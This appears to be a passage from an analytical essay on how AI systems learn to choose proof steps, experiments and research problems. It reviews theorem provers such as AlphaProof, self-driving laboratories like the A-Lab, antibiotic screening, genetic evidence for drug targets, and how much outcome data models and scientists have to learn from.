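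In another family of provers, one step often rules out others and the program frequently has to backtrack. *Prolog Technology Reinforcement Learning Prover* (2020) compares proof search in this setting to playing Go. *Monte Carlo Tableau Proof Search* (2016) used the kind of search found in Go programs, with learned hints, in this type of prover. On one of two datasets, the resulting prover proved 17.9% new problems compared with a conventional prover.

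*Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018) describes rlCoP, a prover that learns from its own attempts. From each state it makes many trial runs, commits to one step, and repeats. A policy model learns which steps the trial runs favored, and a value model learns which states led to proofs. The trained system proved over 40% more problems than a baseline prover that took the same number of steps. Comparing them at equal steps is a fair test of the quality of rlCoP's choices, but it doesn't count the extra time the models need to make them.

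### Guiding a language model's proofs

A language model can generate steps that are not on any list, including ones that introduce a new formula. OpenAI's GPT-f, which Polu and Sutskever (2020) presented in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, takes a goal and generates several candidate steps. The formal system runs them and returns new goals or error messages. In the basic version, which *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) summarizes, the search always continues from the open goal whose steps so far have the highest combined probability. If the model gave one step a probability of 50% and the next 20%, the combined probability is 10%.

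This score measures how expected the steps were, which may have little to do with whether they lead to a proof. Polu and Sutskever therefore trained a value function. They ran the prover on known theorems, labeled each goal it reached by whether it eventually proved that goal, and trained the model to predict the label. They then searched with the value function to produce new labels and repeated the process. GPT-f proved about 56% of the held-out theorems from the Metamath library, compared with about 21% for the best earlier system. Polu and Sutskever credit both the value function and GPT-f's pretraining on general text, so the comparison doesn't show how much the value function contributed.

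*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample et al., 2022) describes a program that searches over whole partial proofs, because scoring goals one at a time is awkward when a step leaves several. The program selects a partial proof, expands its open goals, and passes new estimates of the chance of proving them back up the tree to the theorem. When a step leaves several goals that must all be proved, the program multiplies their estimates. A step that leaves two goals, each with an 80% chance, therefore scores 64%, lower than a step that leaves one goal with a 70% chance. The program proved 65.4% of held-out Metamath theorems, compared with 56.5% for GPT-f. After it also trained on its own attempts at those theorems, without seeing the human proofs, it proved 82.6%.

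The experiments behind these figures for language models compare better guidance with worse, rather than guided search with unguided search. A program that can write any step has infinitely many to choose from, so a search with no guidance would make no progress.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, applies AlphaZero's training loop to Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a network that reads the current goals, proposes steps and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. Every step costs 1, so a state 12 steps from the end has a value of −12. If a step leaves two goals that need 5 and 12 more steps, the value is −12 rather than −17, which encourages AlphaProof to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty. The search converts the value V into a score between 0 and 1:

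Q = γ^(−V − 1)

Here γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ were 0.9, a step with V = −3 would score 0.81 and one with V = −11 would score about 0.35.

When several goals remain, the search favors the one that looks hardest, because proving the easy ones is wasted work if the proof of the hard one fails. The battery director might likewise test the riskiest part of a new cell first.

AlphaProof began by imitating about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. Reinforcement learning then required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems into some 80 million formal statements. Only 60% of the translations were right on 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can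 try to prove or disprove, whereas a wrongly described project in experimental research would be a bad training example.

DeepMind discarded the failed attempts and trained the network only on proofs and disproofs. The value function therefore learned how long successful proofs are, but had no direct examples of hopeless goals.

Hubert and colleagues compared AlphaProof at different stages of training. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that rate even with vastly more search, which is good evidence that learned judgment can improve results in ways that additional search cannot.

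For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. Gemini writes simpler versions, generalizations, possible lemmas (smaller results that could help in the proof) and analogous problems. It then writes more variants based on those that closely resemble the original, until there are hundreds of thousands. AlphaProof repeats its reinforcement learning on the variants and the original problem together. The table gives the average computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and the share of problems solved from past IMOs (excluding geometry) and from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates.

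| Computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 1,000 times as much compute as the 12-hour search, so some of the improvement may come from the extra compute alone. AlphaProof solved over 70% of the IMO problems in number theory and algebra, but about 20% of those in combinatorics.

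At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. It trained for two to three days on variants of each problem it solved. Together with a separate geometry program, it scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. For problems that required an answer as well as a proof, Gemini suggested 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers to one problem and 98% to another, but only 7% to the hardest. Generating many ideas and filtering them works best when the bad ideas are easy to refute.

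### When a score replaces the checker

In some mathematical problems, the goal is to find an object instead of a proof. For example, a cap set is a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line (lines may wrap around the edges). Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. Finding a large cap set is hard, but a computer can easily check one and count its points.

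Google DeepMind's FunSearch (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) keeps a pool of programs that construct mathematical objects. It shows a language model some of the best programs, asks for a better one, runs the result, and adds it to the pool with its score. It found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known method, which dated from 1969. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. The results were worse when DeepMind made the language model revise the same starting program every time instead of building on earlier successes.

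A score can reward partial progress, while Lean's kernel rejects a proof that is nearly right. But a record-breaking cap set doesn't show that no larger one exists. These systems also run each program and measure the result, rather than relying on a learned forecast of which programs will do well. They are therefore better evidence that easily obtained feedback is powerful than that a machine can learn to judge ideas in advance.

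### AI mathematics in December 2026

AI systems are now solving famous open problems faster than mathematicians did. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI is not succeeding mainly by finding counterexamples.

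OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. In September, another OpenAI model proved that solutions to the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The effort used 10,000 agents and took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports questions about unpublished work by outside mathematicians, making it harder to judge how much of the approach came from the model. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the primes are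 spaced.

An internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated December 4. It constructed an exotic sphere, a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that the proof Lean accepted covers one such sphere, which is enough to refute the conjecture. That proof uses a different argument from the lead paper and doesn't cover the further result that there are infinitely many such spheres.

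The broadest evidence comes from October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the original list, and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, so outcome labels are less dependable where nobody has formalized the result.

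### Steps, lemmas and problems

The controlled experiments mostly concern the choice of the next step. From ENIGMA to AlphaProof, models trained on the results of earlier searches found proofs that less-trained or hand-written guidance missed. The 2026 results are far more impressive but provide less evidence about how the models make these choices. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of its October results.

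The 2026 models must also be good at choosing lemmas and methods, since one of October's proofs runs to 199 pages and a proof that long requires many useful intermediate results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recalls a favorite technique of his, borrowed from ergodic theory, that had worked well in unexpected places. OpenAI's model used it in two solutions to problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". Recognizing that a tool from one field will work in another is a large part of what mathematicians mean by taste. However, the published solutions don't show how many other tools the model tried first.

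Researchers have trained systems to choose conjectures, though by narrow standards. Minimo (Poesia et al., 2024) starts with only the axioms of a simple area of mathematics and learns to pose conjectures that it finds hard but can still prove. This keeps the difficulty matched to its ability, much as self-play does in Go, but hard problems aren't always important. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas et al., 2025) used a language model to evolve formulas that measure how interesting a mathematical concept is. The best ones helped a program rediscover more of elementary number theory than hand-written formulas did. The program was therefore learning what mathematicians had already found worthwhile, which is closer to imitating their taste than to predicting which concepts will prove fruitful.

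None of the systems behind the famous results is known to have learned which problems matter. DeepMind wrote AlphaProof's rule for the "interestingness" of training problems, which favors problems that are new to AlphaProof or that it solves only some of the time. Hubert and colleagues call mathematical taste an open research question. OpenAI gave its model the list of 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost about the same, the whole list cost between $400,000 and $4 million. At that price, a company can try every problem on a list without predicting which ones it can solve, but someone still has to choose the problems.

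Language models already help with that decision. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by combining the opinions of several models, which compare pairs of problems for significance, reach, fame and practical impact. It does not describe training the models on how much solved problems turned out to matter. Epoch AI relied on mathematicians' opinions of significance for its own benchmark of open problems (*About FrontierMath*), and Thomas Bloom, a member of its editorial board, notes that mathematicians' tastes differ widely.

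With so many problems solved at once, mathematicians will soon have more evidence about which solutions lead to further work, but early signs such as citations could mislead a model. One of the October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and four other papers in the same release cite it. About six weeks later, the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis made that bound redundant.

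## Learned choice of experiments in drug, materials and automated laboratories

Lean can check a proof step almost instantly, but a chemist has to make a compound and measure it. Fang, Li and colleagues note in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) that each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Each good choice therefore matters more in a laboratory than in theorem proving, but a laboratory has far fewer results from which to learn how to choose.

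### The closed loop

A self-driving laboratory is an automated laboratory that chooses its own experiments. A model predicts the result of each possible experiment and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A rule uses both to pick the next experiment, robots carry it out, and the result updates the model before the next choice. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a robot called Eve established this design in drug discovery, and laboratories have since applied it to catalysts, materials and proteins.

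Suppose the battery laboratory wants the best mixture of four electrolyte ingredients. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar mixtures give similar results. For each mixture, it predicts a bell curve of possible results, narrow near mixtures the laboratory has tested and wide far from them.

The most common rule for picking the next test is expected improvement, as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) explains. It estimates how much a test will raise the best result so far, and counts a worse result as zero because the laboratory can keep its old mixture. For a prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) gives the formula

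expected improvement = (μ − best) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − best) / σ

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of that curve at z.

A laboratory whose best mixture lasts 900 cycles might consider two candidates. One is a small change to that mixture, which the model predicts will last 910 cycles, with a standard deviation of 10. The other uses an unfamiliar solvent, and the model predicts it will last only 880 cycles, but with a standard deviation of 80.

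small change: 10 × 0.841 + 10 × 0.242 = 10.8 cycles

new solvent: −20 × 0.401 + 80 × 0.387 = 22.9 cycles

The laboratory should test the solvent, although it has only a 40% chance of beating 900 cycles, compared with 84% for the small change. This choice depends on the model's uncertainty estimates being accurate. If the solvent's standard deviation were 40 instead of 80, its expected improvement would be 7.9 cycles and the small change would rank higher.

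Expected improvement ignores what one test reveals about other candidates. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a broader rule, which picks the experiment with the highest

expected value of the result + η × information gained − λ × cost − κ × risk

The weights η, λ and κ set the importance of information, cost and risk. The right weights can't be found by experiment, so the director has to decide how many extra cycles a piece of knowledge is worth.

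### The robot scientists

*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) tested automated choice of experiments in biology, using yeast strains that each lacked one gene. If a strain grows only when it receives a certain nutrient, the missing gene probably helps the yeast make that nutrient. The robot proposed functions for the genes, chose and ran experiments to test them, and discarded the proposals that the results contradicted.

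The robot's experiments cost a third as much as always running the cheapest one, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Its choices were also competitive with people's. But the robot was rediscovering gene functions that biologists already knew, and the task was small. Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* lists eight suitable genes and nine available nutrients.

The same project then built Adam, which looked for genes that nobody had identified. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how it worked. Adam started with an enzyme that yeast should have but that had no gene listed in Adam's database. It found genes for that enzyme in other organisms, searched yeast for similar genes, and treated each match as a hypothesis. It then worked out which nutrients should affect a strain without the matching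 gene. Adam could start up to 1,000 growth experiments a day.

Adam produced 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments supported 12 of them. The researchers verified three of these by hand and found published evidence for six more. They count as wrong Adam's conclusion that a certain gene produced the enzyme glutaminase. The gene also helps regulate metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam could not generate this explanation because its model of yeast could not represent that kind of regulation.

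Adam tested all 20 hypotheses, so its results show that a machine can produce good hypotheses in a narrow field, but give little evidence of whether it can choose among them. The 2004 experiment is better evidence about choice. In both cases, though, most of the judgment came from a logical model of metabolism that people had written, rather than one the robots had learned from the results of past research.

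### How many experiments the loop saves

Self-driving laboratories learn more of their judgment from data. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed 42 studies that measured how much this helps. Their main measure is the acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments the comparison method needs / experiments the algorithm needs

Both methods have to reach the same level of performance. The median factor was 6, and the range ran from 1.3 to 100.

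Adesiji and colleagues summarize the algorithms as six times faster than random choice, but their table mixes several kinds of comparison. Of its 33 entries, 19 compare an algorithm with random choice, with a median speedup of 5 times. The others compare an algorithm with evenly spaced tests, people or another algorithm. Researchers ran physical experiments for both methods in only seven entries. Most of the rest replayed old data, so the algorithm could choose only experiments that somebody had already run.

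In one of these replays, the goal was battery life and there were four variables. Expected improvement needed a fifth as many experiments as random choice, while an upper-confidence-bound rule needed half as many as random choice. The rule for turning forecasts into choices can evidently make a large difference.

The savings tend to grow with the number of variables, because random choice rarely finds good combinations when there are many possibilities. The gap between the algorithm's best result and the best found by random choice is widest after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable, then shrinks as random choice also finds better combinations. For the four-ingredient electrolyte, that would be 40 to 80 tests, or roughly two to five months for a laboratory that completes 200 tests a year.

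Random choice is a weak baseline, since no competent chemist works that way. A more demanding comparison in the review tested an optimizer against 50 expert chemists at finding the conditions that maximize a reaction's yield. The problem had ten dimensions, and the yields came from recorded experiments. Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher. By the 15th, the optimizer was ahead on average, and within 50 it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

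This is some of the clearest evidence outside games that learned forecasts can guide choices better than experts do. The chemists, who led early, brought general knowledge of chemistry, while the optimizer had to learn from the results as they came in. A director who chooses one research program every five years never reaches the equivalent of the 15th experiment, so what the director knows at the start matters much more.

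Scientists can also give the model some of that knowledge. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a system that takes two hours to test 30 catalysts for converting carbon dioxide into other chemicals. Its model displays a curve for each catalyst property, showing how that property affects the prediction. Scientists edited these curves to add their intuition about the intermediate steps of the reaction.

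### The A-Lab and the claim of new materials

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) report that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days. For each target, a model trained on published syntheses found similar known materials and suggested up to five sets of ingredients, and a second model suggested a temperature. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured how the product scattered X-rays. Other models used the scattering pattern to infer what the product contained.

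When no recipe gave a yield above 50%, an algorithm used the failed reactions to choose new ingredients. For one compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen, the early recipes formed intermediates that left very little energy to drive the final reaction. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate that left almost ten times as much energy, and the yield rose by about 70%.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the products and concluded that none was a new material. The automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable, and many patterns fitted known compounds better. The predictions also placed each element in its own fixed positions in the crystal, although in real materials different elements often share positions at random. Leeman and colleagues judged that two-thirds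 of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

In a later *Author Correction*, the Berkeley group wrote that "new" meant new to its prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The group removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and checked the other 40 by hand. It confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, so the corrected result is 36 of 57 targets. This count includes partly disordered versions of a target, which is one reason it doesn't contradict the criticism about novelty.

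Even on the corrected figures, the literature was a useful guide to familiar chemistry, and new experiments helped where the literature recipes failed. Models trained on the literature supplied working recipes for 30 of the 36 materials, and did better when the target closely resembled a known material. The algorithm that learned from the A-Lab's own results improved the yield for nine targets, including six for which the literature recipes had produced nothing. Only 30% of the 353 recipes worked.

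The A-Lab chose experiments by whether an X-ray pattern seemed to show the target material, while most readers cared about whether the material was new. Chemists exposed this difference by comparing the products with what was already known, which running the experimental loop faster would not have done.

Another prominent paper on AI and materials provides no reliable evidence, including about scientists' judgment, whether favorable or unfavorable. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described the effects of an AI tool at a large company and the role of scientists' judgment in using it. Its headline results included 44% more new materials and 39% more patents (The Decoder, 2025). After an internal review, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence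 in the data or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

### Screening for antibiotics

A laboratory can also use a learned forecast just once, to rank a long list of candidates. For *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured whether 2,335 compounds stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. About 5% did. They trained a neural network to predict this from a molecule's structure, then used it to rank a library of 6,111 compounds that other researchers had investigated as treatments for human diseases.

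Of the 99 highest-ranked compounds that were not in the training data, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with two of the 63 lowest-ranked. Testing both ends of the ranking was a good design because it shows what the laboratory would have missed by relying on the network, as well as what it would have found.

The best-known result is halicin, a compound previously studied for diabetes, which also cured or reduced infections in mice. The network ranked it 89th. Stokes and colleagues picked it from the 51 because it looked unlike known antibiotics, had low predicted toxicity and had already undergone some development. The network narrowed the list, but people chose to favor an unusual molecule. Four of the five other models they compared ranked halicin between 273rd and 1,987th, so a laboratory using one of those four would probably never have tested it.

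The team then applied the network to more than 107 million molecules and tested 23 of its predictions. Eight worked, a success rate of 35%, compared with 52% on the smaller library. A larger library contains more molecules that the network scores too highly, which may explain some of the drop, but the two libraries also contained different kinds of compounds.

If a molecule stops bacteria from growing in a dish, that is fairly direct evidence that it could be an antibiotic. For most other diseases, the early measurements are less direct. Drug developers often choose a protein, called the target, and look for molecules that bind to it strongly. An algorithm can predict binding well and improve it very efficiently, but the resulting drug won't help patients if the protein doesn't contribute to their disease.

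### Genetic evidence as a predictor of clinical success

Human genetics offers a simple way to forecast which drug targets are worth pursuing. If people with a certain variant of a gene are more likely to get a disease, the protein that the gene encodes may help cause it. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) assembled 29,476 target-disease pairs from drug development records and found this kind of genetic support for 7.3% of them. Among the pairs that reached clinical trials, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to go from the first phase to an approved drug.

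If 9% of programs without genetic support succeed, a factor of 2.6 means that about 23% of those with it do. If a company compares one program of each kind and exactly one later succeeds, it will be the supported one about 76% of the time. That is impressive for a single yes-or-no question, and it fits the record of simple formulas against experts. But most programs have no genetic support, so the question usually can't distinguish between two programs, and most supported programs still fail.

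The advantage was largest in phases II and III, which test whether a drug works, and smallest in phase I, which mainly tests safety. This is to be expected if genetic evidence identifies proteins that affect the disease. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* finds a similar factor of 2.76 with a larger set of genetic associations.

The factor is less certain to hold for a company choosing targets today, because researchers discovered most of the genetic support after the drug programs had begun. The analysis therefore mainly shows that later evidence agrees with earlier successes. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, did test whether genetic evidence predicted later approvals. They found that the association held for Mendelian diseases, which a change in a single gene can cause.

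The factor also describes only programs that companies had already judged good enough for trials, and the odds can be very different before that point. In type 2 diabetes, four of the 19 genes linked to Mendelian forms of the disease encode the targets of approved drugs, compared with only two of the 645 genes that recent studies of common variants added. A laboratory that picked a gene at random from those 645 would therefore have very poor odds, even though all of them have some genetic support.

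Companies have made little use of genetic evidence as a predictor so far. Minikel and colleagues estimate that only 1.1% of genetically supported gene–disease pairs have reached clinical trials. Much of that evidence is recent, and drug development is slow. When genetic evidence did motivate a program, approval came an average of 21 years after researchers discovered the genetic link.

### The choices people made first

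In all these systems, people defined the options and the goal in advance. The A-Lab's failures show how much the options matter. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets it failed to make. Chemists often regrind the product of a slow reaction and heat it longer or at a higher temperature, but the A-Lab's algorithm could not choose these steps. When Szymanski and colleagues reground the failed products by hand and heated them further, they made two more targets.

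Engineers could add regrinding to the list, and each such addition would make the machine's task a little more like a researcher's. But each new variable also requires more experiments. At 10 to 20 experiments per variable, a laboratory that completes 200 tests a year could explore 10 to 20 variables. Choosing between research programs involves many more considerations, most of which aren't machine settings. Language models' general knowledge may reduce the number of experiments needed.

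Broader goals are harder to accommodate. Fang and colleagues describe the full loop in biomedicine, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as still often anecdotal. They propose that AI continuously check hypotheses against new results while scientists choose the experiments. For tuning a reaction, that would give people the task at which the 50 chemists lost. This division of work makes more sense for choosing a drug target, where a binding test gives an answer within days but the clinical benefit stays unknown for years.

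The battery laboratory has a milder form of the same problem. To get results quickly, it might charge and discharge its cells continuously in a warm room, but a car battery spends most of its life parked. A loop that learned from the quick test could become very good at finding electrolytes that survive it, and the director would still need to check whether those electrolytes last longer in cars.

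## Whether AI has more research outcomes to learn from than a human career

A scientist who finishes three projects a year for 40 years sees 120 outcomes of their own, and closely reading two papers a week would add about 4,000 more. A model can train on millions of papers and, in some fields, on tens of thousands of new experiments. A single laboratory that runs 200 tests a year gives a model little to learn from, but the model can also learn from other laboratories' results.

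Some useful lessons are hard to learn reliably from 120 outcomes. Suppose one kind of project succeeds 35% of the time and another 25%. A scientist who completes 60 of each can expect 21 successes from the first kind and 15 from the second, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. With 1,000 of each, the expected gap is 100 successes, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap larger than 40.

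The number of projects matters even more when successes are rare. If one project in a thousand opens a new field, a scientist has an 11% chance of completing one in a career, while a record of 2.1 million projects would contain about 2,100. Scientists hear about other people's famous successes but seldom about similar projects that led nowhere, so they can't easily tell what made the successes different.

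### How many records exist

arXiv, a repository for preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, had received 2,980,812 submissions by March 12, 2026, according to its page *Monthly Submissions* (2026). At recent rates, the total is now about 3.2 million. The free research index OpenAlex (2026) listed 477 million works in January, including 192 million it had just added from repositories and DataCite, a registry used mostly for datasets.

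Most of those 477 million works are not reports of research results. The new additions include datasets and software (OpenAlex, 2025). Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, counted 35.2 million journal articles and reviews from 2018 to 2024, including 5.9 million from 2024. Journals supplied only 35% of the index's records for those seven years, and catalogs of physical samples another 6%. Full texts are also scarcer than titles. OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) mentions access to more than 60 million open-access PDFs.

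Public experiment records are harder to count, because one dataset may hold a single measurement or a million. Collections with clear outcome labels are much smaller than the indexes of papers. Those from the A-Lab, the halicin project and the study of genetic evidence range from 353 recipes to 29,476 target-disease pairs. Each is larger than one scientist's 120 projects, but a model trained on any one of them would learn about only one kind of choice.

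### Papers on the same topic

Papers on one topic often succeed or fail together, because they share methods, datasets and assumptions. Statisticians adjust for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of papers, m is the number on each topic, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two papers on the same topic. Every paper counts in full if ρ is 0, while each topic counts as a single case if ρ is 1. The training data for AlphaGo's first value network had the equivalent of ρ = 1, because all the positions from one game shared one result.

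Suppose a model learns from 2.1 million papers, with 500 on each topic and a ρ of 0.05. These values are only illustrative, but they show how much a weak correlation matters:

2,100,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.05) ≈ 81,000

Publishing more papers on the same topics adds little to learn from. Doubling the papers on every topic would raise the effective number of papers from about 80,900 to 82,400, while doubling the number of topics would double it. More data does help in practice, for instance in predicting citations, but the number of papers overstates how much more there is to learn.

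The same correction applies to people. The scientist's 120 projects amount to about 17 independent cases if they are all on one topic, and the 4,000 papers amount to about 190 if they cover ten other topics. The model's advantage therefore falls only from about 510 times as many cases to about 390 times as many.

The formula is also too pessimistic for some decisions. It describes how well someone can estimate an average across topics, such as how often projects with a certain feature succeed. When a model compares two ideas on the same topic, whatever they share affects both and cancels out. A laboratory choosing between two electrolyte additives may therefore benefit from all 500 papers on additives, if they report comparable measurements. Choosing between research on additives and research on a different kind of battery is harder because the number of topics matters more. At 500 papers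 per topic, 2.1 million papers cover only 4,200 topics.

### What a paper leaves out

A scientist who finishes a project learns much more than whether it succeeded. The battery director might expect a coating to dry overnight and find it still wet in the morning, or expect a cell to fail at one edge and see it fail at the other. Each surprise helps the director correct a small prediction. A paper about the project may record only that the coating dried for 48 hours, and most failed projects never become papers.

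If each project provides 300 of these small lessons, a career provides 36,000. Lessons from one project overlap, so with a ρ of 0.05 the 36,000 amount to about 2,300 independent cases. Counting them reduces the model's advantage from 390 times to about 33. This comparison is very rough, because it doesn't count the many results a paper can report and gives a lesson about drying times the same weight as one about which project to choose. But it shows that the count of 120 outcomes leaves out most of what a scientist experiences.

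Much of this experience could become training data if laboratories recorded it. In AI research, software already logs most of what happens during an experiment, and a company could require its models to write down a prediction before every run. A chemistry laboratory would have to install cameras and sensors, or persuade its chemists to write down many more of their expectations.

### How much people and models learn from each case

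People could still learn more overall if they learned at least 33 times as much from each case. Language learning is one reason to think they might. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Even systems designed to learn from a child's amount of text rarely match those trained on far more. But a language model starts training with no knowledge, and it learns chemistry, law and programming from its text as well as language. A model learning to choose experiments already has that general knowledge when it starts.

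ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, is a better test of how quickly a trained model learns something new. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that scores are based on how many actions a player needs on each level compared with the median person. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% as of March. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, found that Astra generally needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed.

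On these games, the best models learn about as much from each action as ordinary people do. The human players were members of the public, so the result doesn't show how the models compare with experienced scientists. The games also respond immediately and consistently, unlike most experiments. Not all recent models learn this efficiently. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 6% in October.

Part of the earlier gap came from how testers set up the models' memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. Memory is a more serious limitation between projects. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that models in use lack humanlike continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience without losing old skills. A model may learn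 quickly during one battery project but start the next without what it learned, unless somebody saves it in notes or uses it for further training.

How much a system learns from an experiment also depends on which experiment it chooses. Researchers usually design experiments to answer their current questions, while a model reading old papers gets answers to other people's questions. Models that run their own experiments differ in how well they choose them. *EdgeBench* (2026) followed five models as they worked for 12 hours at a time and learned from scores on their submissions. Claude Opus 4.8 finished with the best results even though it submitted less often than GPT-5.5. Weaker models more often changed several unrelated things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. They also kept exploring directions that earlier results had ruled out.

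### Outcomes that are rare for everyone

Neither people nor models have many cases to learn from for the most consequential decisions. A company that does three of its largest training runs a year will have 15 results after five years. If about half met expectations, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters. Grouping the runs by data or network design would leave even fewer cases for each choice.

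A whole research program takes years, so a director may see only six finish, while a model could read about thousands. But programs differ in so many ways that few are close comparisons, and their histories usually describe what a program achieved, and rarely what the same people would have achieved by spending the money on another program.

Ryan Greenblatt expects practice at smaller scales to help with the largest training runs, though imperfectly. To measure how much it helps, a company has to compare forecasts based on small-scale practice with the results of large runs, so having few large runs also limits how well the company can check its forecaster.

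### Ways to get more experience

Copies of a model could each work on a different project and pool what they learn. If 1,000 copies each finished one project a month, they would produce more than eight careers' worth of outcomes every month. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a hypothetical firm in which a central model sends out specialized copies and absorbs their experience through written summaries, shared internal representations or direct changes to its weights. The essay gives its overall picture of such firms a 25% chance of being roughly right.

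Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks that once someone solves continual learning, combining the experience of AI copies working throughout the economy could cause an explosion in AI capability, even without better algorithms. A company can already pool some experience by training its next model on the copies' records. But identical copies tend to choose the same ideas. If most of them pursue the same popular approach, their results will be highly correlated, and the next model may learn little more from 1,000 projects than from a few dozen.

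Developers can also run tens of thousands of small AI experiments to produce training data, and choose ones that differ. With the same ρ of 0.05, 20,000 experiments on a single question amount to only 20 independent cases, while ten experiments on each of 2,000 questions amount to about 13,800.

AI agents can already do some of this work without people. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents to work on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and revised their approach, and they outperformed human researchers there. A single problem provides little variety, but the same setup could produce records of attempts at many problems with measurable results.

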